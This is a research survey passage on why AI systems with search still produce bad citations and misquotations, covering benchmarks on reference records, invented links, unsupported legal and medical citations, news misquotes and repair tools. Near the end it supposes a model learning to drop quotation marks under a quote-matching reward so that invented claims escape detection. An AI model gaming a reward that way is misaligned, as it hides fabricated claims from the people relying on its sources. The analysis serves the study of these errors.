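A search tool, unlike a confidence cut-off, can give a model facts that its parameters lack. Errors that remain after a successful search must have a cause other than missing knowledge, and better reasoning might reduce some of these errors.

### From the query to the written record

Suppose a user wants a source for the claim that labels on each step work better than labels on final answers. A system with search would typically go through five steps:

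1. The model writes a search query.
2. A search engine ranks the documents that match it.
3. A program puts text from the top results into the prompt, often only excerpts.
4. The model writes a claim and attaches a source to it.
5. The model writes the source's record, with its authors, title, year and so on.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* would be a good source here. The table shows how each step could still produce a bad citation.

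| Step | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model doesn't search and cites Harlan and Osei from memory. | Fabricated reference |
| Ranking | The top result is the earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, which found no such advantage. | Unsupported citation |
| Text | The excerpt omits that the results come from mathematics and science problems, so the model applies them to law. | Unsupported citation |
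| Claim | The model adds that step labels stop models from inventing references. | Unsupported citation |
| Record | The model gives the year as 2021. | Corrupted reference |

Several steps can fail together. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered Luther v. Locke, a real case that another judge decided. The search probably matched on similar wording, since the plaintiff's name was Luther and the short order contains the word "judge" nine times.

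For a search that does take place, the chance of a good citation is roughly

P(right document) × P(claim supported, given the document) × P(record correct, given the document)

With made-up values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, this gives 0.65. A tool that made every record perfect would raise the result to 0.72, but the other errors would remain.

### Records that models write after searching

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, is the most detailed test of the last step. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for each paper's BibTeX entry, a structured record that typesetting software turns into a reference. All three models could search the web. Because the user names a real paper, the task measures errors in references to real papers rather than references to papers that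 don't exist.

The models got 83.6% of the fields right. They left out 10.1%, got 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from another paper. Only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field, even under a lenient rule that counted the author field as right if the first author's surname matched. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy on that field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, though about a quarter of the newly failed entries differed only in how a name was written.

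The table gives the percentage of fields that were right for three groups of papers.

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 91.7 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 81.4 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 83.4 |

The three rows differ, so search does not fully make up for missing knowledge. Accuracy drops most for page numbers, from 93.2% for highly cited papers to 41.4% for recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search.

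Memory is only part of the explanation. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, even though its training data ends before both years. Search engines had probably indexed fewer of the newest papers. Gemini's much smaller drop suggests that a better search system can close most of the gap.

The models ran a search for 97.4% of the entries, so these results avoid the doubt about Xu and colleagues' runs, where the search setting may have done nothing. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 entries, 48 of them for highly cited papers, and still got 85.1% of the fields right. Consulting more sources didn't guarantee better records. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and Gemini 8.

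In 65% of the faulty entries, only one or two fields were wrong, so the model had usually found the right paper. Rao and Callison-Burch think models often find a paper and then write its record from memory instead of copying it. This is plausible, but they can't confirm it because the companies don't reveal which text the model used for each field. Some of the pages the model found may not have listed the missing details.

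### Checking the record against a database

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a repair tool, clibib, which fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases without using a language model. In a one-stage version, the model searched the web, passed the paper's identifier to clibib and wrote the entry. In a two-stage version, the model wrote its entry first, a program fetched the database record, and the model compared the two and revised its entry. The table gives the percentage of correct fields.

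| Model | Web search only | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | not tested | 94.9 |

The two-stage version raised the share of completely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been right, compared with 4.8% for the one-stage version. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute these results to separating searching from revising.

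The comparison isn't quite fair because, in the published procedure, the two-stage program looks up the paper by the address or identifier in the test's own data, whereas the one-stage model has to find the identifier itself. This may explain why the two-stage version corrected 57.1% of the fields GPT-5 had taken from the wrong paper and the one-stage version only 15.1%. In ordinary use nobody would give the program the right address, so the result would probably be lower than 78.3%.

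The gains may be inflated because clibib draws on the same database service that supplied many of the test's correct answers. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the analysis on the three subjects for which they had also consulted other databases. The gains there were larger, which makes it less likely that the shared source inflated them.

### Letting the database write the record

In a more radical design, the model never writes the authors, title or page numbers in the finished entry. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The model searches DBLP and chooses a paper, but it passes on only the paper's DBLP key, a short identifier. A program then uses the key to fetch the record and writes it straight to a file.

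Szeider tested this on 104 vague requests, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and compared it with ordinary web search and with a version in which the model searched DBLP but wrote the entry itself. The table gives average percentages over three runs.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, program writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
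| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Not found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Details missing | 11.9 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| Authors missing | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Details wrong | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one. For example, it changed Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad.

Wrong details had already disappeared when the model wrote the entries with DBLP's records in its prompt. It left out some details, such as page numbers, but did not make any up. Having the program write the file fixed the omissions. So this experiment gives little reason to think that a model will falsify a clean record in its prompt, and more reason to suspect that models invent details when the record is incomplete or absent.

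The share of wrong papers barely changed, because a vague request can match several real papers. The model could often resolve this by asking the user a question, but Szeider's test did not allow that. All 104 papers came from DBLP, and the correct answers were DBLP's own records, so choosing the right key guaranteed success. A lawyer or historian would need a database with comparable coverage of their field.

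### Links written by research agents

Many systems now cite web pages instead of formal references. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked whether those pages exist. They tested chatbots with search and deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. If a link was dead, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

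They compared ten systems on the same set of research questions. The table shows six of them.

| System | Links | Invented (%) | Stale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

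The researchers call their figures for invented links lower bounds. But the figures could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented.

They report that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than chatbots with search do, 10.7% compared with 4.8%. The difference comes entirely from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the average chatbot.

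A stale link points to a page that once existed, so the model probably took the address from a search index rather than making it up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had no stale links, so they may have made up addresses even though they had a search tool. However, a few hundred links per model is a small sample.

The rates also vary by subject. In a second test, on questions from 32 fields, 4.0% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave for mathematics questions were dead, compared with 17.4% for questions on healthcare and medicine.

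The repair was a small program called urlhealth, which reports whether each link works so that the model can replace the dead ones. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10% and 20% of the links remained unclassified, mostly because websites blocked the program or required payment. The researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser and found that 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the share of dead links.

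GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, used the same tool badly. It kept returning links that the program had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad. A checker helps only if the model acts on the result. Even then, urlhealth can confirm only that a page exists, and the experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

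### Real sources that do not support the claim

Legal publishers promised early on that search would solve the problem. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which can be literally true even when the tool links to a real case about something else. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 legal questions that they had publicly registered in advance. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said.

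| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without search. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy. The tools' remaining errors were harder to spot than an invented case. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, Robers v. United States, for the opposite of what the court decided. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make at least one error.

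These figures describe older versions of the tools, which the companies have since changed. Newer measurements are scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found only a handful of tests of legal AI, each covering particular products at one point in time. The problem has not gone away. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Automatic checking does not yet solve the problem either. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even checkers that can search were weakest at catching wrong page references and misrepresented content.

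In medicine, too, models can cite real sources that don't support their answers. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), which describes an early version of the SourceCheckup test, found that only 40–70% of the links from models without web access were valid. GPT-4 with search invented no links, but nearly half of its answers contained a claim its sources did not support. The later study of links shows that search does not always prevent invented addresses.

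*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expanded the test to seven models and 800 questions. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and again nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. If every answer had five statements and each independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, 83% of answers would have at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.7⁵). The lower observed share implies that errors cluster in some answers, which are much worse than others, so a warning about the weakest answers could be useful.

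An unsupported statement can still be true. Source support also doesn't prevent a statement from being misleading, since, as *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes, a health source may support a sentence but be out of date or concern the wrong group of patients.

### More searching and less support

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models as research agents on 130 questions. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked. The linked pages supported 24.4% of cited claims for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the lowest share, and 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest.

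Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, well below its predecessor, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, below GPT-5.2's 58.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 came second with 68.9%, although it had the worst record in Naser's audit. Recalling references and representing sources accurately seem to be quite different abilities.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. The table gives the percentage of claims that the cited page supported.

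| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic, so the agents were still finding relevant documents. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

Their scoring may exaggerate the fall. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, their program assigns it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation was not meant to support. Longer reports probably contain more such sentences. The language model that judged the claims also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. But these problems can explain GPT-5.4's much larger fall only if they affected it much more than Claude.

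*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced where the errors began in three open-source systems that each use several models. One model summarises the pages it finds, others combine the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The researchers checked whether each sentence a model wrote followed from that model's input and kept the right citations.

In a system called MS-Agent, combining sources produced far more errors than summarising a single page. The small model GPT-5 nano made mistakes in 0.9% of the sentences it wrote about one page. The larger GPT-5 mini, which wrote chapters from notes on many pages, made mistakes in 61.6% of its sentences, mostly by making claims its notes did not support. Combining sources is the part of the work that most resembles reasoning, so training in reasoning might help here, though the study did not test that.

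The type of error also depended on the system. In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in final reports were unsupported claims, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims. Its orchestrator often attached a precise made-up statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues suspect the weaker model is the cause, but the systems differ in other ways.

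Two simple repairs to AI-Q each raised the share of sentences with adequate citations from 64.5% to about 70%, without making the reports worse. One replaced the combined notes with extracts from the original pages, and the other was an instruction to the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The test used 50 questions and the standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so a gain of about 5 points is encouraging but uncertain.

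### Whether retrieval reduces logical slips

Search gives a model better premises, but the model still has to reason from them. A system might find a real study in which a protected lane raised cycling by 40% and then write that 40% of 100 is 4.

The legal study has the best figures on such errors. Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved and recorded one or more likely causes. For each tool, multiplying the share of hallucinated answers with a reasoning error by the hallucination rate gives the share of all answers with a reasoning error.

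| Tool | Share of hallucinated answers (%) | Share of all answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 28 | 5 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 49 | 8 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 61 | 20 |

Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents and then misread them. In one case, it attributed the defendant's policy to the court, which was only describing it. That is more a reading mistake than a faulty deduction, so the category of reasoning errors includes more than logical slips. The study reports these causes only for the three tools with search, so it shows that many reasoning errors still occur with retrieval, but not whether retrieval made them rarer.

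Poor reasoning can also cause poor retrieval. When Magesh and colleagues asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, apparently because it did not identify the question as one about negligence. A model that analysed the problem first would have written a better query. Better reasoning could therefore reduce unsupported citations in a system with search, even if it adds nothing to the model's memory.

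Other studies confirm that a good document doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them, and found that models gave some wrong answers even when it did. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a model that incorrectly added two numbers from the supplied text. A calculator would fix this logical error, but another search would not.

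None of these experiments counted logical errors on the same questions with and without documents. Such a test would need questions whose facts the model already knows, so that any change in the number of errors came from its reasoning and not from new information.

### Incomplete and misleading documents

Retrieval can also create errors when a model misinterprets what the documents leave out. In an example from the same classification, a model was asked how much money Green Fields Co. raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing.

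Documents that nearly answer a question seem to mislead these systems more than irrelevant ones do. In *I Don't Know* (2026), a GPT model with ordinary retrieval answered 22 of 30 questions confidently when the documents were relevant, and 19 of 30 when they were incomplete. With irrelevant documents, it almost always said that it didn't know. A Mistral model was more cautious, and its confident answers fell from 19 to 8 when the documents were incomplete. *Sufficient Context* also found more wrong answers and more refusals when the text was insufficient, though those questions may have been harder. The same weakness may help explain why, in Kim and colleagues' tests, the methods that used outside knowledge corrected only about a fifth of confabulations.

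A strict instruction to use only the documents prevents some of these errors, but it can also stop a model from answering questions it would otherwise get right. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model such an instruction along with true but irrelevant passages, and it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Without documents or the instruction, it answered 83.7% correctly, about six points more than with normal retrieval. For example, it could name the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team on its own, but replied that it had too little information when the search missed that fact. The questions were about famous people and places, so the instruction would probably block fewer correct answers about obscure papers, which the model could not have recalled anyway.

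The same obedience to instructions is harmful when a document is wrong. *In RAG We Trust?* also altered the passages, and the model repeated the false facts because it had been told to use nothing else. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) also tested small models by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was bad did not work. Careful reading can't reveal a single altered name or date in an otherwise sensible passage. The model has to remember the right answer or have a second source to compare.

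## Studies of quotation from memory and from a supplied text

A model can find the right document and convey its meaning but still misquote it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, gives an example. In May 2025 the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search service, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Perplexity cited a BBC article and quoted Sharon Graham, head of the trade union Unite, on "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Her words in the article were "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation".

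Perplexity's version would have been a fair paraphrase, but it is false as a quotation because readers take quotation marks to mean that Graham used exactly those words. A quotation is accurate only if every word matches and the right person said or wrote it. This strictness matters in practice because attributing exact words to someone can have legal consequences, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the study.

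### Invented, altered and misattributed words

Perplexity altered Graham's words and, in the same answer, invented a quote from a spokesperson for Birmingham City Council. The BBC could not find the statement in the cited article or anywhere else. ChatGPT attributed a real quote to the wrong person. It said Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributed those words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then his economy minister.

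All three quotes are fabricated, because the named sources never said the words, but they probably need different remedies. More careful copying would have fixed Graham's quote, and more careful reading would have fixed Zelensky's. Neither would have fixed the council's quote if the council never made a statement.

Some alterations also change the meaning. A German broadcaster's article quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". In Perplexity's version, the criteria "remain unmet", which is a separate claim about Türkiye.

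The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has documented a series of invented quotes attributed to its staff. In September 2025 EFF reported that the technology site WinBuzzer had quoted Corynne McSherry from an article she never wrote, and that the same journalist had reused the quote in two later stories. The journalist, who also founded the site, told EFF that he used AI tools for research and citations and had noticed that with EFF in particular, "non-existing quotes are manufactured".

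In a later case, the speakers were invented too. Richman (2026), in *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers*, lists five nonexistent EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another story quoting an executive director who doesn't exist either. EFF doesn't know whether the site uses AI, so WinBuzzer is the better-documented case.

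It isn't clear why models would attribute invented quotes to EFF in particular. The cause may be the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found when Claude attributed a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy. A model trained on many real EFF statements may respond to a familiar name as if it knew a particular statement, and its training gives it plenty of material for writing a convincing one.

### Recalling exact words

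A model that quotes from memory has to get a long run of words right. Suppose that, given the correct words so far, the model always gives the true next word a probability of 0.98. If it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it reproduces a 20-word quotation 67% of the time (0.98²⁰) and a 40-word one 45% of the time. If it always picks the most probable word, it gets the whole quotation right as long as that word is the true one at every step. Paraphrasing is much easier because many wordings are acceptable.

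The probability that a model produces the true words depends heavily on how often they appeared in its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues gave models the opening of a passage from the training data and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. Exact matches became more common with larger models, longer openings and more copies of the passage in the data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues found that models generated sequences with ten copies in the data about 1,000 times as often as sequences with one copy.

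A line from a famous speech may appear on thousands of web pages, while a sentence from the middle of a journal article appears almost only in copies of that article. A model could therefore correctly give a paper's title, authors and main finding without being able to reproduce a single sentence of it. This is consistent with Niimi's results for bibliographic details, in which GPT-4.1 recalled titles better than page numbers.

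Repetition can also teach a model the wrong words. Many people quote the line "Play it again, Sam" from the film *Casablanca*, though no character says it. A model that has seen the misquotation more often than the real line might repeat it every time, so asking twice would not expose the error. The invented McSherry quote appeared in three articles, and a later model could learn it the same way.

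These memorisation studies don't give an error rate for quotations in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied the real opening words. A user usually asks what someone said about a subject, so the model has to find the passage in its memory before it can quote it. Published error rates for that harder task are scarce. Charlotin's database records false quotes in court filings, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many correct quotes lawyers took from the same models.

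### Misquotations in AI news answers

There are better figures for systems that can look up the source. In December 2024, the BBC first tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news (Elliott, 2025, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*). Of the quotes the assistants took from BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the cited article, according to The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries* (2025).

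In the second study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the four assistants the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers. For quotations, they checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker.

| Assistant | Answers | Answers with a direct quote | Share of those with a significant quotation problem |
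|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 675 | 190 | 4% |
| ChatGPT and Perplexity | 1,359 | 573 | about 10% |
| Gemini | 675 | 290 | 20% |
| All | 2,709 | 1,053 | 12% |

The combined figure for ChatGPT and Perplexity follows from the other three. Copilot quoted least often (in 28% of its answers, compared with about 42% for the rest) and made the fewest mistakes when it did. About 5% of all answers had a significant quotation problem.

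The first study's 13% is a share of quotes, while the second study's 12% is a share of answers that contain quotes, so the similar figures don't show that the error rate stayed the same. If every answer had two quotes and errors were independent, 12% of answers would correspond to about 6% of quotes. On the other hand, the 12% leaves out problems that the journalists considered minor.

EBU compares the BBC's results from the two rounds. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems, which include misquotations, fell from 31% of 362 answers to 25% of 237. That difference could be due to chance. The products also differed, since the BBC had used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round.

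The study tests finished products, so it can't separate failures of memory from failures of copying. An assistant that cites an article may have had the whole text in its prompt, or only an excerpt. The journalists could sometimes guess what went wrong. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war", when his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Radio-Canada's reviewer noted that several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT had probably extended the quotation marks to include the outlets' words.

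Eighteen of the broadcasters asked their questions in languages other than English. A translated quotation can't match the original word for word, so someone has to judge whether the translation is faithful.

The assistants tested are now old. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the EBU published the results, it was looking for ways to repeat the study on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but no 2026 round seems to have appeared.

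### Letting a program copy the words

If the source text is available, a program can keep quotes exact, so the model doesn't have to copy accurately on its own. DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick et al., 2022), worked this way. It searched the web, placed documents in the prompt, and wrote an answer with a supporting quote. As the model wrote the quote, the program blocked every token that would not continue a passage in the document. If "sales rose" appeared in the document only in "sales rose by 4%", the model could write only "by" after "sales rose".

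The constraint made every supporting quote exact, but people judged answers plausible and well supported for only 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. The remaining failures came from the answer or the choice of quote. The figures rose to 90% and 80% when GopherCite declined to answer the one-third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. Menick and colleagues also cautioned that a claim can be false even when it has a supporting quote.

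A pointer is a simpler way to quote just as exactly. A program numbers the sentences in a document, the model writes only the number of the sentence to quote, and the program inserts the text. Anthropic's Citations feature, released in 2025, works roughly like this. Szeider's system for references did the same with database keys instead of sentence numbers.

Both designs need the source text, so they don't work when a model quotes from memory. They also don't stop the model from putting other words in quotation marks elsewhere in its answer, unless the program checks those too.

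### What a string match can catch

A program can check the finished answer by searching the source for each quoted string, instead of controlling how the model writes. Suppose a council report on a new cycle lane contains these sentences: "Some shopkeepers say the lane has ruined trade. Our figures show that sales rose by 4%." A model might quote the report in four ways.

| The model's sentence | Exact match | Accurate |
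|---|---|---|
| The council found that "sales rose by 4%". | Yes | Yes |
| The council found that "sales increased by 4%". | No | Right meaning, wrong words |
| The council found that "sales rose by 40%". | No | No |
| The council found that "the lane has ruined trade". | Yes | No, it reverses the finding |

The match catches the changed word in the second row and the changed number in the third. It passes the fourth, although the council was only reporting what the shopkeepers said. It would also have passed ChatGPT's misattribution to Zelensky, because the words "balanced and fair" appear in the cited article. To catch the last two errors, a checker has to work out who is speaking.

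Real quotations vary in punctuation and spelling, but allowing small differences when checking them can be risky. Xu and colleagues accepted titles that were at least 90% similar to a real one, character by character. Under the same rule, the false "sales rose by 40%" would pass at about 94%, because it adds only one character to the source, while the harmless "sales increased by 4%" would fail at about 71%. A safer rule would ignore differences in spacing and quotation mark style but require every word and number to match.

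The reliability of a match also depends on the collection searched. In April 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which handles corporate disputes, suspected that a litigant had used AI to write a motion. The court searched the legal database Westlaw and found the quoted words in no state or federal case, according to Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025). Because Westlaw covers American case law thoroughly, that result is strong evidence that the quotation was invented. Searching the open web is less reliable, since it would have found the invented McSherry quote on WinBuzzer and made it appear genuine.

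### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

The same Delaware court soon dealt with a case in which the misquotations disappeared but the false claims remained (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*). On 27 January 2026, the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotes and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using a generative AI tool to revise the brief without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version.

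The correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the brief still cited Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp. for the idea that fiduciaries, the people entrusted with running an organisation, nearly always share its financial interests. Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that Perconti does not contain this idea and concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. But the lawyer insisted in a letter that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

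In July, Will ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them. In November she fined the lawyer but not the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, the tool he used.

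Deleting the quotation marks turned a fabricated quote into an unsupported citation. A program that checked only for false quotes would have passed the corrected passage about Perconti, even though it would have misled a judge just as badly.

A lawyer made this change, but a badly designed reward could teach a model to do the same. Suppose developers give a model 1 point for every quote that matches its source and take away 1 point for every quote that doesn't. Leaving out the quotation marks earns 0, so by the same arithmetic as for TruthRL, the model scores higher on average if it drops them whenever a quote has less than a 50% chance of being exact. That is good if the paraphrase is accurate. If the model has also invented the substance, the reward teaches it to hide the error. To prevent this, the developers would also have to check the paraphrase against the source, which takes much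 more than a string match.

### Step rewards, calibration and quotations

No published experiment seems to have trained a model with step rewards or calibration rewards and then counted its false quotes. A model that became better calibrated on SimpleQA might also quote more cautiously, but nobody appears to have measured this.

GopherCite, a model trained with reinforcement learning on people's preferences, comes closest to a test of abstention. Declining the questions with the least certain answers clearly improved the quality of the rest. But the program guaranteed the wording of the quotes, so the result doesn't show whether a model can tell when it is misremembering someone's words.

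The nearest experiment on quoting from memory is in *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a training method called Quote-Tuning. The researchers had a model write several answers to each prompt, measured how much of each answer appeared word for word in a trusted collection such as Wikipedia, and trained the model to prefer the answers with more matching text. This increased verbatim text by up to 130% compared with the model without this training, and the researchers also reported some improvement in truthfulness.

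That last result suggests that training a model to quote may also make its factual answers more accurate, but it doesn't show that a fix for reasoning would improve quotations. The reward measured overlap with the collection, whether or not the model used quotation marks or named a source, so a model could raise its score by copying common phrases. The experiment didn't measure how often the model attributed invented words to real people.

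The before-and-after comparison suggested earlier for references would also work for quotations, and string matching could do most of the scoring. Researchers could test a model before and after reasoning training by asking it for short passages from famous and obscure public-domain books, once with the text in the prompt and once without. They would count exact quotes, altered quotes, invented quotes and refusals separately.

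Reasoning training is more likely to reduce the quotation errors that remain when the text is in the prompt, because the model can then compare its quote with the original word by word.
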